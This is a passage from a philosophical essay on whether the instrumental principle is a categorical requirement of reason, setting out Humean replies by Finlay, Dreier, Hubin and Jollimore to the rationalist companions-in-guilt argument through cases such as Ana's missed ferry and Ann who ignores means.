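The problem about fixed ends arises only if the husband really ought to be coherent. If the principle states only what rationality requires, and not what he has reason to do, nobody can use it to show that he ought to steal. But this reply removes the authority that made the instrumental principle useful to rationalists against Humeans. Rationalists can instead keep that authority and reject the assumption that people always ought to take the necessary means to what they ought to do. Kolodny and Brunero discuss another problem with that assumption. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission, but he almost certainly won't write the review if he accepts, so perhaps he ought not to accept.

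### Formal and substantive requirements

If the wide form is correct and people ought to comply with it, the principle is categorical in application and in authority, but not in content. A person with no ends satisfies it without doing anything. The husband can satisfy it by stealing, and the man who wants to stay in power can satisfy it by killing his rival, so it does not help show that either of them should hold back. By contrast, Ana cannot satisfy a moral requirement to help an injured stranger by changing her mind about the ferry, or about anything else, if she then walks past him.

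A Humean can use this difference to narrow her view. Instead of claiming that no requirement has authority independent of desire, she can claim only that no requirement to pursue a particular end or do a particular thing has such authority. The instrumental principle is not a counterexample to this narrower claim. Ironically, many rationalists have given her this reply by defending the wide form. Schroeder's list of its defenders in *Instrumental Mythology* includes Korsgaard and Hampton, who press the companions-in-guilt argument hardest.

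There is a reason for restating the view this way. What the instrumental principle requires of someone always depends on ends and beliefs he already has, and he can usually change the ends, at least. A Humean who thinks that what people ought to do depends on their own concerns can accept such a principle much more easily than a demand that ignores those concerns. But she has given up her earlier claim that authority independent of desire is unintelligible. She now has to argue that such authority never attaches to anything with definite content, and explain why not.

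Rationalists can reply that Kant's categorical imperative is formal too. It tells people to act only on maxims (roughly, plans or policies) that they could will as a universal law, and it names no end that everyone must pursue. According to Schroeder, Kant thought that every limit on what people may require of themselves comes only from the condition that requirements must have the form of a law. On this reply, a Humean who accepts one formal requirement cannot object to another on the basis of its content.

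This reply is partly successful. It shows that the Humean can't dismiss Kant's principle just by pointing out that moral demands are substantive, because a formal requirement can demand something specific. Consistency in belief is a formal requirement, and it usually leaves a person some choice about which belief to give up. But someone who believes that the ferry both has and has not sailed has to give up that very belief, whatever else he thinks. Kant in effect claims that some maxims are like this, and that a person who examined them would find that they could not be willed as law for everybody.

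The rationalist then has to show that immoral maxims fail the test, and the instrumental principle doesn't help her do that. Kant argued that nobody can will as a universal law the maxim of passing by people in trouble whenever stopping would spoil one's plans, because everyone will sometimes want help, and the law would deprive them of it. This argument probably applies to most of us. But imagine that Ana is proud and solitary and would rather die than have a stranger help her. If the test depends on what she wants, she passes it, and the resulting requirement is not categorical. If she fails anyway, it must be because all rational agents have to will that others help them, whatever they think they want. Kantians have arguments for that claim, but it demands much more than consistency, and Humeans don't accept it by accepting the instrumental principle. So the reply leaves open that Kant's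 principle is a requirement of reason, but gives no reason to believe that it has moral content.

### Whether a narrow-scope requirement is categorical

A philosopher who prefers the narrow form has a different answer to the companions-in-guilt argument. On this view, Ana is required to intend to leave by nine because she intends to catch the ferry. The requirement doesn't apply to her friend, who is staying at home. It is a plain hypothetical imperative, and nothing about it seems categorical.

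On Schroeder's account, each agent binds herself by intending an end, and no more general rule of rationality explains why she is bound. The rationalist will point to the general rule that, for every agent, if she intends an end and believes a means necessary, she ought to intend the means. On Schroeder's account, this is true of every agent without being a law that binds every agent. Similarly, every driver must obey the traffic laws of the country he is in, though no world parliament has passed a law requiring it. Each country's laws bind the drivers there, and the general statement sums up the results.

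Rationalists can ask why intending an end should bind anyone. A promise to meet a friend creates a duty only for the person who made it, but its power to bind her does not come from another promise. Similarly, having an end may commit Ana to the means whatever her ends are. If some principle is needed to explain this, it looks categorical, and the argument can start again from there. Schroeder's power to bind oneself needs no such principle, but it is not a desire either.

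The narrow form raises a more direct problem for Humeans. Kolodny and Brunero describe a man whose strongest desire is for his health, but who out of habit intends to have a cigarette and believes that he must light up to do so. The narrow form implies that he ought to intend to light up, while a theory that bases what he ought to do on his strongest desires implies that he ought not to. An intention can go against what a person most wants, so a requirement that depends on an intention does not automatically depend on a desire. If the narrow form states what the smoker ought to do, it is false by the Humean's own standards. She can treat it as a claim only about coherence, so that he is coherent in lighting up but ought not to do it. Or she can replace intentions with desires, as Finlay does when he says that each desire gives its own "ought", and accept that this is no longer the "ought"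 that Ana irrationally violated in her chair.

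## The reply that there is no instrumental requirement

Humeans can also avoid the companions-in-guilt argument by denying its first step, that there is an instrumental requirement. There may then be no categorical requirements, and Humeans have not accepted the feature they object to in morality. Few Humeans deny the requirement, because doing so seems to imply that Ana violates no requirement of reason by staying in her chair. Hume may have accepted that implication. Finlay instead rejects the requirement because he thinks nobody can really be in the state Ana seems to be in.

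### Hume's own view

In a passage of *A Treatise of Human Nature* that Finlay quotes, Hume says that reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood, which consists in agreement or disagreement with the real relations of ideas or with matters of fact. He holds that passions, volitions and actions cannot agree or disagree in this way. Ana's staying in her chair, for example, does not describe the world, so it cannot be inaccurate. Hume concludes that actions cannot be true or false, and so cannot be contrary to reason.

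In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, an earlier section of the same book, Hume allows that people call passions unreasonable in two cases. One is when a passion rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, and the other is when we choose "means insufficient for the design'd end" because we have misjudged causes and effects. Even then, he says, only the judgment is unreasonable.

*Was Hume a Humean?* (Millgram 1995) argues that Hume's view of reasoning leaves no room for an instrumental principle. On Millgram's reading, Hume argues that all reasoning is either mathematical or empirical, that neither kind produces practical conclusions by itself, and therefore that reasoning never produces them. This argument is valid only if it concludes that there is no practical reasoning at all, including reasoning from ends to means. Millgram adds that Hume's remark about reason being the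 slave of the passions fits this reading better than the usual one. If the instrumental principle were true, people would be irrational not to adopt the new desires that their reasoning about means called for, and so the passions would have to obey reason. Suppose someone wants a persimmon, works out that he can have one by fetching it from the top of the refrigerator, and has no competing desire, but does not come to want to fetch it. On Millgram's reading of Hume, he has made no mistake. Most people's desires do respond to such discoveries, but only because people happen to be built that way.

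Hampton reads Hume similarly. In a passage quoted by Kong (2013) in *Hume and Practical Reason*, she says that on his view "there are no rational standards of action". Korsgaard reaches a similar result. According to Hubin, she takes Hume to identify a person's end with what he wants most, and what he wants most with what he actually does. Nobody could then fail to pursue his own ends, so nobody could violate the instrumental principle.

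Hubin doubts that Hume held this view, and cites the remark about insufficient means. If we sometimes choose means that won't achieve our ends, our ends can't simply be whatever our conduct reveals. This is good evidence against Korsgaard's account of Hume's psychology, but it doesn't show that he accepted the instrumental principle. The people in Hume's remark are mistaken about causes and effects, and someone who takes the means she wrongly believes to be necessary doesn't violate the principle. Hume goes on to say that as soon as we see that our means are insufficient, our passions yield to reason without opposition. Here he predicts what people will do, but doesn't judge someone whose passions don't yield. He also says that men "often act knowingly against their interest", but a person's interest need not be what he intends at the time.

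Kong objects that readers like Hampton look for a Kantian kind of authority in Hume and, when they don't find it, conclude that he had no conception of practical reason. She finds such a conception in his account of how people living together express and affirm their values. Even if she is right, this doesn't help the instrumentalist, because practical reason on that conception is not mainly a matter of taking means to ends.

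Modern Humeans who want an empty list can't simply borrow Hume's argument, because its first premise, that all reasoning is mathematical or empirical, is what someone who believes in practical reasoning would deny. According to Millgram, the premise seemed obvious to Hume because he thought of ideas as something like mental pictures, which represent things by resembling them. Two pictures with the same content can differ only in brightness, which Hume called vivacity, and he had already used those differences to separate sensations, memories, beliefs and imaginings. Desires didn't fit anywhere on this scale, so he treated them as states that represent nothing, and reasoning can only work on states that represent something. Hardly anyone now accepts this theory. Hume himself withdrew the claim about brightness in an appendix to the *Treatise*, and Millgram finds a more instrumentalist argument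 in one of Hume's later books.

### Finlay's two conditions

Finlay defends Hume's conclusion without relying on Hume's theory of ideas. He holds that a command of reason must meet two conditions. It must be logically possible to act against it, since a principle that nobody could violate cannot guide anybody. It must also be evidently reasonable, so that anyone using her reason can see that the demand is legitimate and nobody can sustain an intelligible challenge to it. He argues that no version of the instrumental principle meets both conditions.

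Hubin illustrates the first condition with the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who wants above all to be obeyed. When the little prince can't help yawning, the king orders him to yawn, and when fright stops him from yawning, the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. When the prince asks him to command a sunset, he consults an almanac and promises one at about twenty to eight. Nobody disobeys the king, but his orders make no difference to what anybody does.

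Finlay begins with the rough principle that if someone desires an end and an action is a means to it, she ought to perform that action. People often violate this principle, but it is not a reasonable demand, because she may be unable to perform the action or may not know that it would help. There may also be several ways to reach the end, and nobody needs to take them all. Finlay therefore limits the principle to means that the agent believes she can take and believes to be necessary. If a bus and a taxi would both get her to the quay in time, the necessary means is to take one or the other. He also lets her give up the end instead of taking the means, and he replaces desires with intentions, for the reasons discussed earlier with the sapphire ring and world peace.

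The principle also has to be about what people intend at a given time. Suppose that on Monday someone adopts an end that will require him to post a parcel on Thursday. It would be absurd to tell him to post it on Monday, and if he abandons the end on Wednesday, he need not post it at all. But on Monday he can already be required to intend to post it. The revised principle is that, at any time, an agent who intends an end and believes that some action she can perform is necessary for it ought either to intend that action or to stop intending the end.

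Finlay accepts that this version is evidently reasonable. He doesn't think it is too lenient in requiring only an intention, because he thinks that intending to do something now is already trying to do it.

### Why intending the end might include intending the means

He then argues that nobody can violate it. To intend an end, he says, is to intend to act so as to bring it about. The necessary means is whatever one has to do to bring the end about, so to intend "the necessary means", under that description, is also to intend to act so as to bring the end about. Since these are the same intention, nobody can intend an end without intending "the necessary means" to it.

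This doesn't yet show that the agent intends the particular action she believes to be necessary. Finlay imagines wanting to spot a kitten on the floor of a dark room. He believes that he must turn on the light and that doing so will startle the fish. He intends to turn on the light but doesn't intend to startle the fish, even though he believes that these are the same action. So someone can intend A, believe that A is the same action as B, and not intend B. Perhaps, then, he could intend the necessary means to spotting the kitten without intending to turn on the light.

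Finlay replies that an intention gives a person's deliberation a goal. The man who intends to see the kitten will look for a torch if the bulb fails. If the fish sleeps on, he won't tap on the tank, because startling the fish doesn't help him see the kitten. But he believes that he can see the kitten only by turning on the light. As long as he believes this, his efforts to see the kitten will be efforts to turn on the light, so he intends to turn on the light.

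On this argument, anyone who does not intend the means she believes necessary does not intend the end either. Finlay thinks this explains why the instrumental principle seems undeniable. The version that nobody can reasonably challenge is a truth of logic about intention, so nobody can violate it. When rationalists want examples of people violating the principle, they switch to another sense of "willing an end", such as desiring it or having once resolved on it, in which the principle is no longer obviously reasonable.

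### Smokers, roller coasters and forgotten intentions

Rationalists answer that people violate the principle every day, as when a smoker resolves to quit and then lights another cigarette. Finlay replies that if the smoker's end is to quit at some time or other, he doesn't have to refuse this particular cigarette, because he can still quit tomorrow. If he has instead resolved never to smoke again, starting now, Finlay says he can't imagine the man knowingly lighting up while still holding that intention. The smoker may have given up in self-disgust, newly resolved that this cigarette will be the last, or told himself that the deadline hasn't passed yet in the Pacific time zone.

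In Korsgaard's example, a woman has resolved to get over her fear of roller coasters by riding one, but walks away in terror when the moment comes. Finlay says that as she turns away she is no longer resolved to ride it. He allows that strong emotion can also make people lose sight of things they know, but then they don't realise that their actions conflict with their ends, and their mistake is one of belief.

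Forgotten intentions are harder for Finlay to explain. A man can intend to post a letter on his way home, know that this means turning left at the corner, and walk straight on because he is deep in conversation. He seems to have the intention and the belief even though he isn't thinking about either. Finlay gives four answers. The lapse may be a failure of memory rather than a practical failure. Perhaps the man doesn't really intend to post the letter at that moment, and saying that he does is a convenient simplification. The examples rationalists rely on, such as the smoker, are not cases of forgetting. And even if this version met both conditions, that would not show that there is a requirement of reason, because an account based on desires might explain the facts better.

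Finlay's first answer is more convincing than his second or third, because we would call the man absent-minded rather than irrational. The second is too strong, since the same reasoning would imply that people lose most of their beliefs whenever they think about something else. The third is true, but one kind of violation is enough to show that the principle can be violated. The fourth depends on whether Finlay's account of "ought" works.

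Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century moral philosopher, described a different failure, in which we resolve to do something but, when the time comes, do something else out of passion or habit without having cancelled the resolution. People can do that, but Finlay denies that it is always irrational. If as a child he had resolved never to make his own children eat vegetables, and had never consciously cancelled the resolution, he would not be irrational to insist now that his daughter eat hers.

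Suppose that Ana's ferry sails at half past nine and she needs half an hour to reach it. She has told her friend that she can't stay and has asked her sister to meet the boat. At nine she knows that she has to leave, but she goes on sitting there. Finlay has to say that by then she no longer intends to catch the ferry. This is clearly right by a quarter past nine, when she knows that it is too late, but it is much less clear at nine. She hasn't decided to stay the night, and if her sister rang she would say sincerely that she was about to leave. Our evidence that someone intends something usually comes from many parts of her behaviour, and one failure need not outweigh the rest.

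Finlay's own account of intention makes this possible. He says that intentions involve dispositions to track a target, and a disposition can be present without showing itself, as a sugar cube is soluble even while its foil wrapper keeps the water out. If tiredness or dread can interfere with Ana's disposition in a similar way, then for a minute or two she may intend to catch the ferry, believe that she must get up, and not intend to get up. Finlay can reply that if she isn't even trying to leave, she doesn't intend to leave now. That is true, but leaving is only the means. Her end, catching the ferry, is half an hour away, and he allows that people can intend to do something later without trying to do it now. The roller-coaster rider is a weaker example for rationalists because her end is so close that walking away is practically the same as abandoning it.

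So Finlay probably hasn't shown that nobody can violate the principle, though he has shown that violations are rarer and briefer than rationalists suggest. He also admits in a note that it may be irrational to choose a worse means over a better one for no good reason. For example, someone might walk to the quay in the rain when she could take a free bus. She intends a means that will get her there, so she doesn't violate the version of the principle about necessary means. Finlay says he would try to extend his argument to such cases, but he doesn't do so in that paper.

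### Whether a requirement must be possible to violate

Even if nobody could violate the instrumental principle, that would show it isn't a requirement only if Finlay's first condition is correct. Hubin raises doubts about conditions of this kind with an example from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The experimenter told participants to give someone electric shocks, without telling them that the person would receive none. Suppose one participant refuses because he accepts a norm against harming the innocent. The norm guides him even though he couldn't have harmed the person whatever he did.

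This example doesn't affect Finlay's version of the condition, which requires only that violation be logically possible, because the man could have harmed somebody if the wiring had been different. Another of Hubin's examples does bear on it. He imagines listening to a visiting speaker's proof, wrongly thinking that it contains a fallacy, and keeping quiet because he thinks it bad form to expose a guest's fallacies in public. Again the norm guided him, even though the proof was valid and it was therefore logically impossible for him to expose a fallacy in it.

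Finlay could reply that the norm of politeness forbids something people can do to other speakers, whereas on his view nobody can violate the instrumental principle. But Hubin's example shows that a person can follow a norm because she wrongly believes that she might otherwise violate it. Similarly, if Finlay is right about intentions but Ana has never heard his argument, she might remind herself of the instrumental principle and get up. The principle would have guided her even though she could not have violated it. Guiding her is not enough to make the principle a requirement with authority, because people can also follow a rule that has none, and Hubin agrees that principles must make some demand to count as norms. Hubin thinks the trouble with the king's orders is that the king fits them to what he expects people to do anyway.

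Finlay's second condition is also open to question. Many people reject the correct answers to well-known puzzles about probability and can argue against them intelligibly, but they still ought to accept those answers. If requirements of reason don't have to be evident, a rationalist can defend a version of the instrumental principle that people violate, and admit that it needs an argument. But she would then lose the advantage of a companion that everyone already accepts.

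### What remains of everyday "oughts"

We constantly tell people what they ought to do given what they want, and someone who denies that there is an instrumental requirement needs to explain what we mean. On Finlay's account, every "ought" is relative to some end. "Ana ought to leave by nine" means roughly that leaving by nine is what catching the ferry calls for. Let D stand for "she desires the end y", M for "doing z is a means to y", and O with a subscript for "she ought, relative to that end, to do z". Finlay accepts a general principle of this form:

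(D & M) → O_y

The rationalist needs an "ought" with no subscript, but this principle only sums up separate facts about particular ends, as in Finlay's reply to step 2. Each "ought" has authority for someone only if she cares about the end in its subscript.

This "ought" differs from the one in the instrumental principle. If the ferry company has moved the last sailing forward to nine, Ana ought, relative to catching it, to leave by half past eight, whether or not she knows about the change. The means also need not be necessary. We can tell a visitor that if she wants to see the island she ought to go by boat, though she may also fly. Finlay thinks a rationalist cannot account for this "may", because ignoring a command of reason would be contrary to reason. He also thinks people never need to be told to take means they already know to be necessary for their ends. When we say "you ought to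 leave by nine", we are telling them about the timetable, reminding them of it, or prodding them to make up their minds.

Finlay explains accusations of irrationality using Hume's distinction between calm and violent passions. A football player who commits a foul in a rage, and so loses his team the match, acts against desires he has had all season and will still have tomorrow. When we call him irrational, we judge him from the standpoint of those lasting desires. The smoker is irrational in the same sense, although he has violated no instrumental norm. But the criticism can guide the player only if his lasting desires move him at the time. If we add that they ought to move him, we are still judging him from the standpoint of those desires.

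Hubin likewise reduces reasons to relations between actions and the agent's ends. Some moral error theorists, who hold that ordinary moral claims are false, use this kind of reduction to reject moral reasons while keeping hypothetical ones. If the reduction is right, the fact that Ana has a reason to leave by nine is no more mysterious than the fact that a key fits a lock. In that case the parity premise is false, because the instrumental "ought" lacks the authority that Humeans object to in morality.

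Such a reduction easily explains "Ana ought to leave by nine". It is less good at explaining what seems wrong with her in the chair, which she could correct just as well by giving up the ferry. Hubin recognises this fault, and says that an agent makes "a special kind of practical error" if her actions would not achieve her ends even if the world were as she believes it to be. But then she has fallen short of a standard, and rationalists can ask whether it binds her if she doesn't care about it. Hubin would say that it doesn't, and Finlay avoids the question by denying that Ana can make the error.

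### Accepting the failure but not the requirement

Other philosophers agree that people sometimes fail to take the means to their ends, but doubt that there is a separate requirement to take them. Joseph Raz defended this position in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005). In a passage that Finlay quotes, Raz says that pursuing the means is part of what it is to have an end, and that this has "misled some into thinking that instrumental irrationality is impossible". He thinks that feelings of conflict, guilt or remorse can show that a person still has an end he is neglecting. Finlay replies that people also feel remorse about ends they only wished for, or think they should have adopted. This is true, but remorse could still be some evidence of an end without proving it.

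Finlay counts Raz among the philosophers who think we use principles of rationality to assess people, not to guide them. Someone with poor eyesight falls short of a standard of good vision, but nobody thinks the standard gives her a reason to see better. If the instrumental principle is like this, Ana is irrational to stay in her chair, but her only reasons to get up are whatever reasons she had to catch the ferry.

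Niko Kolodny's doubts about whether there is any reason to be coherent, which were already a problem for the wide-scope form, lead to a similar position. According to Finlay, Kolodny thinks that when we criticize someone as irrational, we are pointing out what is wrong with her conduct from her own point of view. Ana presumably thinks that she has good reason to be on her way. We can tell her that she isn't doing what she thinks she has reason to do, without adding that she also has a reason to make her attitudes cohere.

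K. L. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, treats Raz's objections as special cases of the broader worries that Kolodny and Broome raised about coherence. Those worries apply equally to the requirements to have consistent intentions and to intend what one believes one ought to do. A Humean who uses Raz's objections to reject the instrumental principle will therefore find it hard to keep the other two requirements.

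Sylvan thinks that instrumental rationality has problems of its own, and that much of the reasoning philosophers call instrumental is really something else. Suppose I want to respect your privacy, and so decide to knock before I come into your room. Knocking is what respecting your privacy amounts to here, not a means of producing some further thing. Or suppose I want something light and vegetarian, see that the only such dish on the menu is a salad, and find that I would enjoy it. I have moved from a general intention to a more specific one, and needn't be eating the salad as a means to anything. These examples show that less of our reasoning is instrumental than we might think, but they don't by themselves show that none of it is. Sylvan's paradigm of instrumental rationality, if there is such a thing, is someone who intends to bring about peace and so intends disarmament. He argues that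 even in cases like this, the rationality of the second intention is better explained by the way the person values what she intends.

His view is less useful to Humeans than it seems. He rejects the instrumental principle but still holds that practical rationality has a structure of its own, which he does not reduce to responding to apparent reasons. A Humean who accepted this would have to ask whether these other standards have authority that does not come from any desire. If they do, the companions-in-guilt argument can be made with them instead of the instrumental principle.

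### The cost of an empty list

Many philosophers think that a view with no instrumental requirement refutes itself. Finlay quotes Nicholas Sturgeon, who says that Hume's strict account of what is unreasonable "is not worth taking seriously". Millgram thinks the view should be the starting point, and that anyone who believes in practical reasoning should have to argue against it. He says that someone who has never had a bleak morning when reasoning about what to do seemed like empty posturing is either very lucky or complacent.

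Each version of the reply faces a different objection. On Millgram's reading of Hume, the man who wants the persimmon but makes no move towards the refrigerator has made no mistake, which is very hard to believe. On Finlay's view, there is no such man, but we then have to deny that people still have some ends that they sincerely say they have. If we follow Raz or Kolodny, we can accept that there are such people and still criticize them. But we have to give up the idea that their incoherence gives them any reason to change, and it is doubtful whether we can give this up only for means-end incoherence.

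The reply also has a drawback for the Humean in her dispute with the rationalist. It removes the rationalist's companion in guilt, but it provides no new objection to morality. Finlay objects that nobody can violate the instrumental principle, whereas people can obviously violate a requirement to help injured strangers. Any objection to that requirement must instead be that someone could intelligibly ask why she should comply, or that a desire-based account better explains our moral judgments. Humeans were already making both objections before the instrumental principle entered the dispute.

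On Finlay's account, a moral "ought" is also relative to an end. Ana ought to stop relative to the good of the man lying in the road, just as she ought to leave by nine relative to the end of catching the ferry. The only difference in authority is that she happens to care about the ferry.

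## The reply that the instrumental principle is the only categorical requirement

A Humean who cannot believe that Ana does nothing wrong by staying in her chair can accept steps 1 to 3 of the companions-in-guilt argument and stop there. But the Humean then has to explain why the instrumental principle is the only categorical requirement. If she says only that one such requirement is enough, she has given no reason to accept this one and reject the others.

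*Practical Nihilism* sets out Korsgaard's grounds for doubting that anyone can explain why the instrumental principle is the only categorical requirement. Instrumentalism lies between nihilism, on which there are no practical reasons at all, and richer views that add prudence or morality. Korsgaard argues that whatever persuades someone to move from nihilism to instrumentalism can also persuade her to go one step further. Likewise, a nihilist can turn any objection that an instrumentalist makes to a Kantian into a parallel objection to instrumentalism. To answer Korsgaard, a Humean needs an argument for accepting one requirement that doesn't also support accepting a second. James Dreier offered such an argument in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997).

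### A woman without the rule

Dreier's argument concerns the means/ends rule, which he calls M/E. Under this rule, if you desire to do one thing and believe that you will do it by doing another, you ought to do the other. Jollimore (2005) quotes the rule in a note in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*.

Dreier asks us to imagine Ann, who lacks this rule and is a different woman from Ana. Ann wants to hear a concert on the radio and believes that she will hear it if she changes the batteries, which are in her hand, but this doesn't motivate her to change them. The same goes for everything else she wants. She may be able to recite M/E, but as Jollimore says, what counts is whether she is motivated to act as it requires.

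A Humean who wants to give someone a reason usually looks for a desire that the action would serve. We might tell Ann that people who follow M/E get much more of what they want. She would agree, but we have only described another means to things she desires, and she isn't moved by means. Suppose we could give her a desire to follow M/E, and she believed that she would follow it by changing the batteries. To act on that desire, she would still have to take a means to something she desires, which is what she doesn't do. A further desire to act on her desire to follow M/E wouldn't help her either.

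The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this form of argument to a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle but refuses to draw the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true, but the tortoise still won't draw the conclusion. He lacks the practice of inferring, and no extra premise can supply that, just as no extra desire can supply what Ann lacks.

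Dreier concludes that unless an agent accepts M/E, no desire could give her a reason to do anything. Accepting the rule is a condition of being open to reasons at all, so the rule has a status that no other principle has. He also concludes that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

### What Dreier concedes and what he keeps

Dreier concedes to the Kantian that the authority of M/E cannot come from a desire. Ben's case showed only that someone might lack a desire to take the means, but Ann's case shows that the desire would be useless to anyone who needed it. So a person cannot excuse herself from M/E by saying that she has no desire to follow it, which makes M/E a categorical requirement.

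The Humean keeps everything else. Suppose that Ana accepts no principle requiring her to help strangers. We can still give her a reason to stop for the injured man by pointing out that he is the captain of the ferry she wants to catch, and that it won't sail without him. So a person who lacks the moral principle can have reasons, including reasons to do what the principle requires. But if Ann lacks M/E, nothing we could offer her would be a reason. The same test excludes a requirement of prudence, since someone who cares nothing about next year can still have reasons to do things today.

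This gives the Humean a principled place to stop. It also makes the one exception less mysterious. Mackie doubted that anything in the world could direct our actions whatever we wanted. Dreier explains the special status of M/E without any such thing, by looking at what it takes to act for a reason. A Humean can now revise step 4. She no longer objects to every requirement whose authority comes from no desire. She objects to those that people could lack and still have reasons, and she asks the rationalist to explain the authority of moral requirements as well as Dreier explains the authority of M/E. (Whether a principle so hard to do without is a fair companion for morality in the first place is a separate question, on which Christopher Cowie has raised a general objection.)

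### What Ann's case leaves open

M/E differs from the instrumental principle. It concerns desires instead of intentions, it covers any means instead of only necessary ones, and its "ought" has narrow scope, so it implies that the husband ought to steal the sapphire ring. But Ann's trouble doesn't depend on these details. She would be just as badly off without the more careful version, and a Humean can repair M/E by reading "ought" as "has some reason".

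A more serious difficulty is that M/E contains two claims, which Hubin separates in *What's Special about Humeanism* (1999). The first, which he calls pure instrumentalism, is that anyone with a reason to bring about an end has a reason to take the means to it. The second is the Humean claim that reasons depend on what the agent desires or values. Neither claim implies the other. Someone might accept the first and still think that a person's reasons come from what is objectively valuable.

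Ann needs something like the first claim, because she has to be able to get from an end to an action. But a Kantian who helps the injured man because duty requires it also has to work out how to stop the bleeding, and without a rule for getting from ends to means she would be as helpless as Ann. So Ann's case supports a rule that rationalists already accept, and it doesn't show where our ends get their authority. Even if all practical reasoning has to use this rule, it doesn't follow that the rule is the source of that authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection, that even if nobody could have a practical reason without being disposed to take the means to her ends, nothing follows about what anyone has reason to do.

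It is also unclear whether Ann has a reason to change the batteries. If she has one but can't respond to it, then people can have reasons that nothing in them responds to, and a rationalist can say the same about someone who is indifferent to the injured man. If she has no reason, then M/E gives no reason to a person who lacks it, whereas rationalists think that a moral requirement gives a reason even to someone who lacks any moral concern. Dreier does better to take the second option, since it preserves the difference between M/E and morality. But he then concedes less to the Kantian. M/E would apply to every agent because it is already part of every agent's psychology, and a Humean who thinks that reasons depend on the agent's psychology has little cause to object.

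Ana's failure also differs from Ann's. Ana usually takes the means to her ends, but one evening she doesn't, though she is still able to have reasons at the time. If M/E matters because nobody could have reasons without it, that explains why agents must generally be disposed to follow it, but not yet why Ana must follow it that evening. A Humean can reply that the rules of a language apply to each sentence, even though a speaker who makes one mistake is still speaking. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the speaker has a reason to avoid each mistake, so it doesn't show that Ana has a reason to be coherent on this occasion.

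Peter Railton used the regress for a slightly different purpose. Someone who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality seems to be asking whether complying would serve her ends, so she is already committed to instrumental rationality. If she says that this commitment is just another end she could drop, Railton answers that treating it as an end leads to a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that she can think of it as a capacity and still ask why she should exercise it. People have many capacities they would sometimes do better not to use. It would be strange for most of us to ask this about taking the means to our ends, but the regress doesn't make the question unintelligible.

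### Jollimore's comparison with belief

Jollimore begins with a difference in how people treat instrumental and moral requirements. Almost everyone thinks that if an action would achieve an agent's ends, she has a reason to do it, and nothing more needs to be shown. Fewer philosophers think that moral requirements give reasons automatically. Dreier's argument seems to justify this difference, and Jollimore tests it by asking whether a parallel argument works for belief.

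The tortoise refuses to apply modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". We therefore can't give him a reason to believe something in the usual way, by getting him to accept premises that entail it. This makes modus ponens as indispensable to believing for reasons as M/E is to acting for them. If indispensability showed that all ultimate reasons for action are instrumental, it should also show that all ultimate reasons for belief come from applying formal rules to what we already believe.

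That conclusion is hard to accept. Suppose a man believes that weather forecasters are frauds, that the satellite pictures are forgeries and that somebody has tampered with his barometer. His beliefs are consistent, and he draws every conclusion that follows from them. There is excellent evidence that a gale is coming, but nothing he believes implies that it is. It seems obvious that he has a reason to believe it anyway. Jollimore says that purely formal methods need something to work on, which some other sort of method has to supply. Nobody infers from the importance of logic that there are no good or bad ways to acquire the beliefs we reason from. So the importance of M/E gives us no grounds to infer that there are no good or bad ends.

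Jollimore thinks it must be possible, at least in principle, to doubt rationally whether the sciences provide compelling evidence. Someone who refuses to believe them, like the man who distrusts the forecasters, might be foolhardy, and we might well call him unreasonable, but Jollimore finds it a stretch to call him irrational. He adds that someone might regard the reasons that morality provides in the same way. On that view, Ana has a reason to stop for the injured man and is unreasonable if she walks past him, but she breaks no formal rule and is not irrational. This will disappoint rationalists who want to show that she is irrational. But the companions-in-guilt argument is about authority, and a requirement can give people reasons even if those who ignore it are not irrational.

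Humeans can answer Jollimore in two ways. One is to accept the parallel and say that reasons for belief are purely formal. Subjective Bayesians come close to this. They hold that a person's degrees of confidence must obey the laws of probability and change in the right way as evidence comes in, but that she may start from almost any degrees of confidence that obey those laws. On this view, the man who distrusts the forecasters may be making no mistake if he was suspicious enough to begin with. Some defenders of the view think that shared evidence will eventually lead most people to similar degrees of confidence. It is a serious position, but few people would adopt it just to save Dreier's argument.

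The better answer is to reject the parallel. Beliefs are supposed to fit the facts, and evidence gives us reasons to believe things because it bears on what the facts are. If Hume was right that passions represent nothing, then an end has nothing to fit, so nothing could count for or against an end as evidence counts for or against a belief. This is a good reply, but a Humean who can defend it doesn't need Dreier's argument, because the claim that ends have nothing to fit already casts doubt on moral requirements, whatever we say about Ann. A rationalist denies this claim when she says that the man's injury counts in favour of helping him whatever Ana wants.

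### Hubin on criticism that nobody can shrug off

In his 1999 paper, Hubin considers what else might entitle the Humean to stop at the instrumental principle. He describes Humeanism as "the theory to beat" and asks whether it deserves that position. Economists, other social scientists and decision theorists mostly rely on something like it. Hubin doesn't put much weight on this, since its popularity in those fields may not rest on any serious philosophical assessment. In a note he also reports Stephen Darwall's argument that the interesting part of decision theory doesn't depend on Humeanism. The formal theory specifies how to choose under uncertainty once we have a ranking of outcomes, and it works equally well whether the ranking reflects what an agent desires or what would be preferable for some other reason.

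According to Hubin, people are drawn to Humeanism because it connects reasons with motivation. Reasons should be able to move people, and on the Humean view they come from states that do. But the connection can't be too tight, because people sometimes fail to do what they know they have most reason to do. So Humeans say that an agent will be moved by her reasons insofar as she is rational. Korsgaard pointed out that every theory can say the same. If I hold that people have a reason to do whatever everyone would approve of from some ideal standpoint, I can add that anyone who is rational, in my sense, will be moved by such reasons.

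Hubin thinks that the Humean can still say something her rivals can't, provided that pure instrumentalism is uncontroversial. He defends it against some strange cases. In one, a hiker dying of thirst in the desert has a reason to drink a pint of ale, which the Devil offers him in exchange for his child's soul. Hubin says that the hiker has a reason to hand over the soul, but that his other reasons outweigh it so heavily that mentioning it would be misleading. In another, a man longs for the respect of his estranged brother, and a surgeon offers to produce it by operating on the brother's brain. Hubin thinks that the man may have no reason to agree, because he never wanted respect of that kind. Once we describe his end fully, the case doesn't show a reason for an end failing to transfer to the means.

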